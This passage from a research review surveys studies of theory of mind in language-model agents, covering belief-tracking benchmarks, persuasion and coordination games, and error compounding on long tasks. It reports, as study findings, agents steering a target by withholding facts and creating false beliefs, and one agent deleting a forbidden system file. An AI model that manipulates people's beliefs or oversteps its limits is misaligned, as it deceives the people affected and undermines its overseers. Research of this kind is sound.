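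The contrast was weaker for the models. GPT-6 Sol also did better on fourth-order controls, but by a smaller margin, and the other three did badly on both types of question. The controls are not easy, since the fourth-order ones for the narratives depend on 2.7 events on average. Still, the number of events isn't the only obstacle for these models.

The 20% score at fourth order also depends heavily on how the models had to answer. With extended thinking, their average rose to 60.5% at fourth order and 57.9% at fifth. The low scores therefore apply to models that reply at once, and an agent with time to think before it acts should do much better.

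Claude Opus 5.5 scored 34.0% across all the questions on the narratives when they were open-ended and 92.4% when each had seven answer options. The options barely changed GPT-6 Sol's score and slightly lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's. You and colleagues suggest that options provide cues and let a model eliminate wrong answers, so they treat the open-ended scores as the main result. But the wrong options were other places or states from the same story, often including the true place or state. These are hard to eliminate without following the beliefs, so Claude Opus 5.5 can probably follow more of them than its open-ended score suggests.

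### How a model retrieves one character's belief

*Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces how models reach their answers, which scores alone can't show. It studies three open models, mostly Llama-3-70B-Instruct but also Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The stories are very simple. For example, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. All the questions are first-order. The model has to say what Bob or Carla believes one of the containers holds, or "unknown" if that person has no way of knowing.

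A language model processes text through a stack of layers. Each layer updates an internal representation of every word, partly by drawing information from earlier words. Prakash and colleagues found that the model answers a question about Carla's cup in roughly these steps:

1. It labels each character, container and drink by order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second.
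2. At the word "coffee", it stores copies of the labels for Carla and the cup next to the label for the drink. The copies work like an address.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies their labels to the end of the prompt, where the answer will go. These copies work as a pointer. The model finds the stored address that matches them and retrieves the drink's label, "second drink".
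4. It uses that label as a new pointer, goes back to the second drink in the story and retrieves the word "coffee".

The paper calls each retrieval a lookback. The labels are useful because the model reads the story before the question. Storing information under an address lets the model later retrieve whichever piece the question requires.

The best evidence for the detour comes from copying a representation from one story's prompt into another's. In one story, the right answer is "coffee", the second drink. In the other, the characters appear in the opposite order with new drinks, and the right answer is "tea", the first drink. The researchers took the representation at the end of the "tea" prompt and inserted it at the same place while the model processed the "coffee" prompt.

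In the late layers, from about layer 56 in Llama-3-70B, the transplant made the model answer "tea", because the model had already retrieved that word. In layers 34 to 52, the model instead answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. There the transplant carried only the label "first drink", and the first drink in the current story was beer. A model that passed the answer forward from word to word would not be expected to answer "beer".

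If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, Bob should know what is in Carla's cup, and the process changes. The model assigns a label to the added sentence, keeps one copy of the label there, and passes another to the words that follow, including the question. When the copies match, the model retrieves information about Carla and adds it to what Bob knows.

To test this, the researchers transplanted parts of a story in which one character could see the other into a story in which the character could not. Replacing the sentence about observing changed the answer from "unknown" to the drink, but only in the early layers. Replacing the question and answer words worked only in later layers. In the layers between, neither replacement worked alone but both together did, which is expected if the two copies have to match. The retrieved information is probably the observed character's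 order label, though the researchers couldn't confirm that using stories with only two characters.

These experiments explain how the models succeed on easy stories, since Prakash and colleagues used only examples that the models answered correctly. They found signs of the same process in a more natural set of stories. With three characters, three containers and three drinks, all three models could still answer when nobody saw anyone else act, but none could do so consistently when the story specified who could see whom. This is a serious limitation for nested beliefs, which depend on this kind of information. However, all three models date from 2024, and newer ones may have overcome the limitation.

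### Answering a shallower question

Answering a nested question could in principle require a series of lookbacks, one for each person in the chain. You et al. found little sign of this in two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, with extended thinking turned off. They prevented the question and answer from drawing on one paragraph of the story at a time, then measured how much less likely the model's original answer became.

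When the models answered correctly, the answer depended almost entirely on the paragraph describing the event that settled the whole chain. Hiding that paragraph reduced the answer's probability by a factor of more than 100,000, while hiding a paragraph that settled one of the shorter chains reduced it by a factor of less than two. In a separate experiment, information about each person in the question went from that person's name to the end of the prompt without passing through the other names. The models therefore seem to search for one event that fits all the names, much as the models in the lookback study searched for one drink that fitted Carla and the cup. You et al. caution that their experiments don't rule out intermediate steps, and they did not look for order labels.

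When the answer was wrong, the search had often ended at the event that settled a shorter chain. In the cake story, this would mean answering "fridge", which is where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks the cake is. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's matched the answer to a shorter chain. Across all orders, 81% of these errors for Gemma and 90% for Qwen depended most on the paragraph that settled the shorter chain. Hiding the paragraph with the right answer made almost no difference.

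This evidence has two weaknesses. First, a fourth-order question has three shorter chains, and their answers may cover most of the places in the story, so a random wrong answer would often match one of them. Second, hiding the paragraph about the fridge will make a model less likely to answer "fridge", whatever led to that answer.

Gemma, Qwen and GPT-4 evidently often answer an easier question than the one in the prompt, at least when they reply without thinking first. On certified questions of second order and above, Gemma scored 64% and Qwen 56% when a shortcut, such as considering only the last person's belief, gave the right answer. Both scored about 10% when no shortcut worked. At second order, most of their wrong answers gave the last person's own belief. GPT-4 showed the same tendency in 2023 on HI-TOM, where it kept repeating its answers to the first-order questions, which are about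 the last person in the chain.

### Writing down who saw what

HOPTRACE, the remedy from You and colleagues, uses the model only for reading and an ordinary program to work out the nested beliefs. The model reads the story once and writes a record for each event that changes what someone believes about the object. Each record gives the object's new place or state, the people whose own beliefs changed, and who could see whom learning about it. For the cake story with Dan at the window, the last record would give the cupboard as the place, list Amy and Dan as the people who now believe the cake is there, and note that Dan saw Amy but Amy didn't see Dan. If Amy wrongly thought that Ben was watching, the record would mark Ben as a supposed observer.

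The program then takes a question as a list of names. For each prefix of the list, it searches backwards through the records until it finds one that settles that prefix. For Amy alone it stops at the cupboard, for Amy and Ben at the oven, and so on until it reaches the table for the full list. Only the last search determines the answer, but the others leave a trace that a person can check. The same records can be used to answer any number of questions about the object.

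The four recent models averaged 76.6% with HOPTRACE on the certified questions for the 100 narratives. They averaged 55.2% when told to reason step by step, and about the same with TimeToM and RecToM, two earlier methods that split the problem into many separate model calls.

| Average of the four models | 1st order | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 90.3% | 62.0% | 49.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
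| TimeToM | 72.5% | 67.5% | 45.8% | 48.3% | 42.5% |
| RecToM | 74.5% | 64.8% | 49.0% | 45.0% | 41.3% |
| HOPTRACE | 91.8% | 67.0% | 72.8% | 70.3% | 81.0% |

The improvement is large from third order upwards and persists with extended thinking. In that setting, HOPTRACE averaged 83.2% on fourth-order questions and 85.8% on fifth-order ones, about 23 and 28 points more than direct answers. It also used far fewer tokens, about 4,200 per story to answer all nine questions, while TimeToM used 86,000 and RecToM 165,000 to answer five. At second order, HOPTRACE did no better than TimeToM, and GPT-6 Sol did considerably worse with HOPTRACE (70% against 83%). Red and Blue faced second-order questions when they had to coordinate over a key, so HOPTRACE helps least at a depth that agents are likely to need.

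Stronger models may not need the program. When models had to apply the search rules to their own records without it, GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came close to their results with the full method, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3 Flash fell to about 30%. For the two stronger models, most of the benefit apparently comes from writing down who saw what before answering.

HOPTRACE depends on accurate records. On a sample of 90 questions, it scored 73% with records that a model had written and 100% with correct ones. The perfect score is less impressive because the researchers used HOPTRACE's rules to design the questions, but it does mean that the errors on this sample came from the records. Qwen3-32B often failed to record that someone had watched in secret, or that one person wrongly thought another was watching. On the full set of questions, HOPTRACE raised Qwen3-32B's score from 25.3% to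 only 38.7%, and Gemma 4 31B's from 33.2% to 67.7%.

HOPTOM also favours the method because its stories closely fit the format of the records. On HI-TOM, which other researchers wrote, HOPTRACE averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for step-by-step reasoning. That is a real gain on unfamiliar stories, but it provides little evidence about deep nesting because few of HI-TOM's questions involve it and the answer key is unreliable.

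Less tidy stories would probably lead to worse records. In *OmniToM*, Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues (2026) had models list what every character in a short story believed, including beliefs about other characters' beliefs. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 61.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both missing beliefs and wrong ones. The models were more reliable at recovering the facts of a story than at working out which characters knew them. Some answered every question about a story correctly but still listed a character as knowing about an event that happened while that character was away. The exact scores depend a good deal on the grader, and went up by 14 to 19 points when Bawatneh and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with Llama 3.3 70B.

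HOPTRACE can only handle definite beliefs about a particular fact, such as where an object is. It cannot record that Ben is fairly sure, or that Carol half trusts what Dan told her. It also needs an account of who saw what. A story provides one, but an agent under partial observability often lacks it, as Red did after messaging Blue about the key.

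## From stating a belief to acting on it

If somebody asked Red where Blue thinks the key is, Red might correctly answer "in the drawer" and still not send Blue a message. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) introduced names for these two abilities in *Position*. Literal theory of mind is the ability to predict what another agent will do or to correctly answer questions about its beliefs. Functional theory of mind is the ability to choose actions that fit what the other agent believes or will do. False-belief stories, HI-TOM and HOPTOM all test the literal kind, as did the questions Li and colleagues asked agents during the bomb game.

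Testing literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what someone else will do, is usually enough with people, because they normally take such predictions into account when they act. Riemer and colleagues argue that researchers can't assume this of a language model, which may use unrelated processes to answer a question and to choose a move.

### A correct prediction and a bad move

Their first experiment used rock, paper, scissors. The opponent was a program that made the same move in all 100 rounds, and the model could see how every earlier round had gone. A win added one point and a loss subtracted one. If the opponent always plays rock, a player who always plays paper scores 100 points. A player who picks at random wins, ties and loses about equally often, and ends up near zero.

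The measure of functional theory of mind is regret, the number of points a player misses by not making the best possible reply. If *b*ₜ is what the best reply would have earned in round *t*, and *r*ₜ is what the player actually earned, then over *T* rounds

regret = Σ (*b*ₜ − *r*ₜ), for *t* = 1 to *T*.

Random play has a regret of about 1 per round here. To measure literal theory of mind, the researchers had the model predict the opponent's next move and counted how often it was right. They also calculated the regret the model would have had by always playing the best reply to its own predictions.

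| Player | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had followed its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| LLAMA-2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

LLAMA-2 70B, a model from 2023, predicted almost all of its opponent's moves but played about as badly as a random player. Against an opponent that has played rock for 50 rounds, random play gives up an average of one point per round compared with playing paper. No opponent can exploit random play, but that protection is useless against one that keeps playing rock.

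The model could make these predictions without representing an opponent. This version of LLAMA-2 only continues text and hasn't had the further training that makes a chatbot. After a long list of rounds in which the opponent plays rock, "rock" is the obvious next word. The chat version predicted slightly worse (92.1%) and played slightly better (0.86), as one would expect if continuing a pattern explained most of the accuracy.

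A stronger model, LLAMA-3 70B Instruct, still had a regret of 0.24 per round when its prompt included the move the opponent was about to make. Emphasising the need to maximise reward lowered this to 0.15. In a second game, the prisoner's dilemma, regret with the same emphatic prompt was 0.77 when the prompt included the record of earlier rounds and 0.21 when it did not. Much of the regret therefore seems to come from difficulty reasoning over a long prompt, and less from failing to use a prediction to choose a move.

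DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B, which was trained to reason step by step, showed the opposite pattern. It played almost perfectly while predicting fewer than two-thirds of its partner's moves. But when the partner's moves depended on the model's, it played very well in one of three games and badly in the other two.

The split also appears in Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two players want to attend a concert together but prefer different composers. Van Duijn and colleagues recount that GPT-4 could state that taking turns was the fair solution, but did not take turns when it played. They connect such results with the "knowing–doing" gap that other researchers found in poker.

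### Household tasks with private facts

In all of these games, the players know everything except the next move. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 tasks that are closer to Red and Blue's problem with the key. Two to four agents, usually three, share a simulated house and have to open or close furniture and put objects in the right places. The shared instructions are vague, and different agents privately know the details, such as which cabinet or table is meant. Each agent cannot enter certain rooms and can send only a few messages. In 57% of the tasks, agents can message only certain teammates, and in half of the tasks, agents also have private side goals.

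A task's formal goal combines physical facts with facts about knowledge. For example, it may require that the bowl is on the table and that agent A knows that agent B knows this:

K_A(K_B(the bowl is on the table)).

Here, an agent knows something if it has seen it or heard it from a teammate. Goals can nest the knowledge of up to three agents. Only the physical part of a goal counts towards solving the task. The knowledge part is used for questions at the end of the episode, such as what state a teammate thinks the fridge is in. Each episode therefore has one score for acting and another for answering these questions.

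An AI coding agent wrote the tasks. A planning program checked that each task had a solution, counting seeing something and sending a message as moves. Two language models then judged each task's quality and rejected any in which agents' private facts included instructions for coordinating.

In the last check, agents attempted each task with every private fact revealed to all of them, and Juneja and colleagues discarded the tasks the agents failed. Without this check, an agent might fail simply because it can't find an object or operate a cabinet, and 51% of the generated tasks were unsolvable even with full information. A task that passes is feasible for agents that know everything, but some of the seven models in the main experiment might still not complete it reliably under those conditions.

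The researchers divided the tasks into a standard and a hard split and gave each model three attempts at each task. On the hard split, no model solved any task in all three attempts, while accuracy on the belief questions averaged 45.0%. Juneja and colleagues conclude that leading models can often state what their partners know but can't reliably use that knowledge.

### One failed relay

In one task, a picture frame belongs on a particular cabinet in the kitchen. Agent 0 knows it is cabinet 43 but cannot enter the kitchen. Agent 1 knows the frame is on a stool in the closet but cannot enter the closet. Agent 2 can enter both rooms but knows neither fact. If Agent 0 had sent a message at the start naming the cabinet, the others would have had the information they needed.

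Agent 0 instead spent its first four turns looking for objects and moving between rooms. On turn 5, Agent 1 guessed cabinet 40 and told Agent 2 to fetch the frame and put it there. Agent 2 did this by turn 10, and the two then told each other that the job was done. Agent 0 did not name cabinet 43 until turn 16, as the episode was ending.

Juneja and colleagues blame Agent 0 for not foreseeing that Agent 1 would guess. Agent 1 also made a mistake seen in the bomb game when it passed on a detail it had invented.

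The researchers examined 40 failures by hand and classed 37 as breakdowns in sharing or using knowledge. In seven, as here, an agent shared a crucial fact only after a partner had acted on a wrong guess. In eight, an agent did something without making sure the relevant teammate knew about it. In four others, agents wasted scarce messages on the wrong recipient or on unimportant content. Agents also asked a partner to act in a room the partner could not enter, or mishandled a private goal. One agent told its teammates that it was about to close a fridge that the team needed open.

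This audit probably overstates the role of theory of mind. In the main example of the second pattern, an agent opens a fridge and tells nobody. Its silence can't have caused the task to fail, because only physical goals count towards success and the fridge was open. In another example, an agent with a vital fact twice tries to message a teammate it can't reach, the second time after an error message has named the only teammate it can reach. That looks more like overlooking a rule than misjudging what a partner knows. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot test based on failures of multi-agent systems, also distinguishes failures of theory of mind from coordination failures caused by problems of protocol, tool use or design.

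There is better evidence that agents struggle to decide whom to tell. When Juneja and colleagues included instructions for coordinating in the private facts, such as asking a partner to open the fridge and pass on the result, the average success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%.

### Checking the gap between answering and acting

The headline result compares 0% success on hard tasks with 45.0% accuracy on belief questions, but the two figures are measured differently. The 0% is the share of tasks that a model solved in all three runs, while the 45.0% is an average over single runs. Averaged over single runs, success on hard tasks was 5.2%. When an answer had to be correct in all three runs, accuracy on belief questions was 16.4%. Models did better on belief questions by either measure, but the 0% adds little, because a model that solves one task in 20 will rarely solve the same one three times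 in a row. Every model solved at least 10% of the hard tasks in at least one run.

The gap disappears on the standard split.

| Average over single runs | Standard: tasks solved | Standard: beliefs correct | Hard: tasks solved | Hard: beliefs correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
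| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 (some runs missing) | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini (some runs missing) | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 (some runs missing) | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
| Average | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

The models solved about as many standard tasks as they correctly answered questions about, though both Gemini models were considerably better at acting than at answering. Only o3 and GPT-5.4-mini fit the description of being able to state beliefs but not use them.

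From the standard to the hard split, task success fell by about 13 points and accuracy on the belief questions rose by 26. About two-thirds of the gap between the two scores on the hard split therefore comes from better answers. The tasks may have become harder to carry out while the questions became easier, in which case the two scores do not measure the use of the same knowledge.

The researchers' selection of tasks also lowers the success rate. The coding agent studied examples from the existing pool to generate new tasks. GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed 90% of the examples used for the hard split and 80% of those used for the standard split. A further filter kept a task only if a model failed it with private information and succeeded with full information. The researchers did not filter tasks by whether models answered the belief questions wrongly, so the low success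 rate is little evidence of how models' ability to complete tasks compares with their ability to answer belief questions.

Selection doesn't fully explain the drop in success rates. The failures of three other models guided the generator, yet the Gemini models' success rates also fell, from around 40% to around 5%. The hard tasks must therefore contain something difficult for leading models in general.

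The scores are also less precise than you would expect from 300 tasks. The paper gives 150 tasks per split, but the percentages and error bars fit only 40 tasks with three runs each. Three runs of 150 tasks would give Gemini-Pro's 39.2% a standard error of about 2.3 points. The paper reports 4.5, which matches 120 runs. On the hard split, o3's 5.0% is six successful runs out of 120. For the last three models in the table, the researchers counted missing runs as failures, which could help explain why DeepSeek-v3.2 got no belief questions right on the standard tasks but over a third right on the hard ones.

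The agents also answered the questions after the episode was over, when later messages and events might have revealed what a partner had not known. A correct answer therefore does not show that the agent had the right belief when it needed to act.

### Creating a belief by moving objects

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (June 2026) allows a fairer comparison, because its tasks come from a fixed set of goal types and each has a matching question version. The agent has to make characters believe certain things without talking to them. In one task, Olivia must end up in the cafeteria and the laptop at reception, with Olivia believing the laptop is in the break room. The agent can move Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send Olivia to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. Olivia doesn't see the last move, so she still believes the laptop is in the break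 room.

In the question version, the model reads a story in which these events have already happened and says where everything is and what Olivia believes. It passes only if every answer is right. The tasks combine up to three such goals, include beliefs about other people's beliefs, and take place in five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception. Forty people did the acting version using a drag-and-drop display.

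| False-belief tasks (440 per model) | Passed by acting | Passed by answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| People | 54.8% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 84.1% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.2% | 10.0% |

The three models in the middle answered far better than they acted, which supports the distinction that Riemer and colleagues drew. GPT-5, from August 2025, acted about as well as it answered. But it passed 74 items only in the acting version and 62 only in the answering version, so a wrong answer was a poor predictor of failure at the task.

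Part of the gap for the other models may come from planning. A model can answer questions one at a time, but to act it has to find a sequence of moves that leaves every goal satisfied at once. It could correctly predict what Olivia would believe after each move and still lose track of the plan.

The best objection to GPT-5's result is that the task may require little understanding of people. Characters go wherever the agent sends them, and explicit rules determine what they see, so GPT-5 might succeed by searching through these rules as it would in a puzzle about locks and switches. The comparison with people is also rough, since the human participants used a different interface and had to pass two practice tasks first. The participants' results varied less between settings than GPT-5's did, which suggests GPT-5 relied more on the details of each scene.

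True beliefs were much easier to create than false ones. Claude 3 Haiku completed one of the 440 false-belief tasks but did as well as people when all the beliefs were true. An agent can often create true beliefs by putting everything in its place while the characters watch, but to create false beliefs it has to control what each character misses.

### Finding out what someone knows

An agent can infer Olivia's beliefs from where she has been, but in most conversations it has to ask what the other person believes. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) used a persuasion game to test whether o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, and human players would ask.

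The persuader wants a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things that the target may like, dislike or not care about, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine, but the target doesn't know four of them. In one game, the target initially prefers proposal C, and the persuader wants it to choose A. The target likes fast AI development and safety. If it learns that A speeds up development and that C reduces safety, it switches to A. If it also learns the advantages of B, it chooses B. The persuader therefore has to reveal two of the four unknown facts and withhold the other two.

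A persuader who reveals facts at random rarely succeeds. After *n* random draws, with repeats allowed, the chance of having revealed both helpful facts and neither harmful one is

*P* = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the probability of avoiding the two harmful facts, and the bracketed term is the probability of drawing both helpful facts when every draw comes from the remaining seven. Their product peaks at about 7.5%, at six draws.

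The persuader could see what the target knew and valued in half of the conditions and had to ask in the other half. The first target was a program that answered questions truthfully, never volunteered information, and always chose the best proposal according to what it knew. In later experiments, people replaced the program, first with values the researchers assigned and then with their own.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | Success of o3 | Success of human persuaders |
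|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Visible | 65% | 22% |
| Program | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Person with assigned values | Visible | 66% | 35% |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| Person with own values | Visible | 94% | 54% |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |

When o3 could see the program's information and preferences, it was about three times as successful as people. When it had to find these out for itself, it did no better than chance. In that second condition, human persuaders asked an average of 6.1 questions per game and revealed 2.5 facts, while o3 asked 4.7 questions and revealed 5.3 facts. A persuader who revealed five different facts at random would avoid both harmful ones only one time in six.

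Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 associates situations with persuasive strategies, whereas people also understand mental states as causes that they can act on. They acknowledge that the model may instead have trouble planning over several turns or keeping track of what it has learned, and that a target who never volunteers anything is unlike the partners in the cooperative conversations in its training data. The 65% success rate supports these more modest explanations, because o3 could usually work out what to say when it was given the target's beliefs and values. It had difficulty finding them out. The literal–functional distinction doesn't cover this failure, because an agent that never learns what its partner believes has no correct belief to act on.

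The results with human targets are weaker evidence about theory of mind because people can be persuaded in other ways. The researchers worked out what the program would have chosen after the same conversations with role-playing targets. In the hidden condition, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal in 2% of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a human. Some of the difference comes from ties, where the program kept its original choice but people could choose the persuader's proposal as a favour. The advantage of o3 over human persuaders was not significant in either hidden condition with human targets, and the 94% figure is based on 18 games.

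### Do answers and predictions share a source?

Literal and functional theory of mind would tend to go together if a model used one consistent account of how beliefs and desires lead to behaviour. In *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026) looked for such an account in a May 2024 version of GPT-4o.

In the first set of problems, a man named Jason stands next to a closed box, with a covered basket about 50 steps away. Each contains apples, oranges or both. The model is told what Jason believes is in each container and which fruit he likes, and predicts which container he will open. He should choose the nearby box unless he thinks it holds only fruit he dislikes. The second set applies the same logic to someone at a film festival who can see a film that starts in five minutes or one that starts in 90 minutes, and has beliefs about the genre of each.

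GPT-4o's predictions in each setting resembled those of a program that reasons from beliefs, desires and costs as people do. But its predictions for the fruit problems correlated only moderately with its predictions for the matching film problems (0.48, where 1 would be a perfect match). The researchers also gave GPT-4o the action and asked it to infer the mental state behind it. Its inferences about beliefs correlated well across the two settings (0.78), but its inferences about desires barely did (0.18).

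Muchovej and colleagues then checked whether GPT-4o's predictions and inferences agreed within one setting. If GPT-4o infers from Jason's walk to the basket that he dislikes apples, it should also predict that a man with that dislike and the same beliefs would walk to the basket. Its answers often failed this test, even when the scoring accepted any inference that led back to the observed action. They conclude that GPT-4o has no single causal model of minds.

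The settings may be too different to support this conclusion. Waiting an extra 85 minutes for a film is unlike walking across a room, and a sensible person might accept one and not the other. It would help to know how closely people's answers correlate between the two. The low figure for desires may also be a result of guessing. If Jason thinks the nearby box contains both fruits, opening it doesn't show which he likes, so the model has to guess, and its guesses may not match.

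Muchovej and colleagues tested only GPT-4o, in November 2024, and read its answers from the probabilities it gave to possible next words. The model therefore could not reason before answering, and reasoning first made a large difference to newer models on HOPTOM's nested questions. The researchers expect other models to show similar inconsistencies.

They also argue that consistency matters in practice, because a consistent model should cope better in situations unlike its training data. Riemer and colleagues put less weight on how a model produces its behaviour. In their view, an agent that adapts well to its partners has functional theory of mind whether or not it contains an explicit model of their minds.

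## Why a single agent fails on long tasks

Some of the failures in the last section may have had little to do with reasoning about other minds. An agent that loses its plan or forgets which cabinet a partner named will fail even if it understands the partner well. Agents have the same trouble when they work alone on long-horizon tasks, which take many steps that depend on one another.

Suppose Red is now on its own and has to fetch the key from the kitchen drawer and open the chest in the workshop. It may have a bad plan, such as looking for the key in the workshop first. It may have a good plan but make a mistake in carrying it out, such as naming the wrong drawer in a command. It may forget where it first saw the key, because that observation has dropped out of its prompt or is still there but no longer affects what Red does. Or it may have a false belief about the current state. If its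 attempt to pick up the key fails and it overlooks the error message, it will try to open the chest with a key it doesn't have.

In every case Red ends up in front of a locked chest, so you can't tell the cause from the final result. But different causes need different remedies, so a longer prompt might help an agent that forgot where the key was, but not one that overlooked an error message.

### How errors compound

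Even a reliable agent will usually fail if the task is long enough. Suppose each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing *n* steps is then *p*ⁿ. With *p* = 0.99, an agent completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time.

The same formula gives the length *H* at which the chance of success has fallen to some level *s*. Setting *p*ᴴ = *s* and taking logarithms gives

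*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 100 steps | Length with a 50% chance of success | Length with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps | 2 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

When errors are rare, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can manage. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a point to a single-step score, but it lets the agent manage tasks about ten times as long.

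Real tasks break the independence assumption, sometimes in the agent's favour. An agent that makes an error on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten errors does as well as one with 99.9% accuracy and no repairs. Errors may also cluster in certain tasks. An agent that is perfect on half of its tasks and 98% accurate per step on the other half has an average accuracy of 99%, but it completes 57% of 100-step tasks instead of the 37% given by the formula. But accuracy may also fall as a task goes on, which makes the formula too optimistic.

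### Failing with the plan in hand

Sinha and colleagues found such a fall in a task that only required the model to carry out steps. The prompt supplied all the knowledge it needed in a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received one word as its plan, looked up the word's number, added it to the running total and replied with the new total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the correct replies are 88 and then 57.

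The main experiment used seven open models from 2025: Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. Each worked through 100 sequences, answering without reasoning first. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its sequences, which corresponds to an average accuracy of at most about 95.5% per turn.

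The models could look up numbers or add them almost perfectly over long runs when either was their only task. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. It declined much faster when they also had to look up the numbers.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the decline came from the prompt getting longer with each turn, from the model's own mistakes building up in it, or both. To separate these causes, they rewrote the model's earlier replies and measured its accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier replies were correct, accuracy was still lower than on the first turn, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they replaced more of the replies with wrong totals, an effect they call self-conditioning.

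A likely explanation is that language models learn to continue text in keeping with what came before, much as LLAMA-2 could predict "rock" after a long list of rocks. After a series of wrong totals, they may therefore produce another wrong total. The larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B were almost perfect on turn 100 after a correct history, but they also got worse as more errors were inserted.

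Reasoning before answering removed the effect in Qwen3 models trained to reason. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. The training may have made these models aim for the right answer rather than a continuation that fits the earlier text. The harness also deleted old reasoning from the prompt, and the models' new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. An agent can ignore its past answers only if everything it needs is elsewhere in the prompt, as the words and the dictionary were here.

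Other remedies were less successful. Gemma 3 models told to think step by step still did worse after a history with errors. Telling models to recheck the previous total helped Gemma 3 at first, but the extra text soon filled the prompt, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new errors while checking. Deleting all but the most recent turns did help, because in this task the latest total sums up everything before it, as a good belief record would for an agent.

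The researchers also measured how many words a model could add up in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Grok 4 managed 384, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones have replaced them.

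It is less clear how often self-conditioning causes failures in ordinary agent tasks. Sinha and colleagues read other researchers' notes on failed attempts and looked for agents that kept repeating their own mistakes, a pattern that resembles self-conditioning. They estimated that it appeared in 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that need research and tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text). But an agent may repeat a mistake because it still lacks whatever it needed to avoid the first one. Only the experiment with rewritten histories distinguishes between these explanations.

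### Sorting the failures

In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (April 2026), Wang, Bai and colleagues studied failures in more realistic settings: websites, a computer's command line, databases and a simulated pair of robot arms. They took tasks that agents could already do and lengthened them by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks together. Together, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 failed in 1,995 of 3,132 attempts.

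Success rates held up at first as tasks got longer, then dropped sharply, at a different length in each setting. With the robot arms, the GPT-5 agent's success rate fell from 92.6% on the shortest tasks to 40.7%, 25.9% and 7.4% on longer ones. Independent errors would explain the first drop only if a task of the next length were equivalent to about 12 of the shortest ones in a row. But the longer tasks may also have been harder for reasons other than length, and the percentages appear to come from only 27 runs at each length.

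To find out why attempts failed, Wang and colleagues had a language model read the logs and assign one of seven labels, most of which correspond to the causes in Red's example.

| Label | Example | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Planning error | Exports a list of customers instead of displaying it | Bad plan or slip |
| Memory limitation | Loses figures from earlier pages once they drop out of the prompt | Forgotten fact |
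| Catastrophic forgetting | Deletes a system file although the prompt still forbids it | Forgotten fact |
| Environment | Carries on as if a failed command had worked | False belief |
| False assumption | Takes "126 records found" to be the number of reviews | False belief |
| Instruction | Overlooks an exception in the request | Misread task |
| History error accumulation | Bases later results on a table with a missing filter | Earlier error carried forward |

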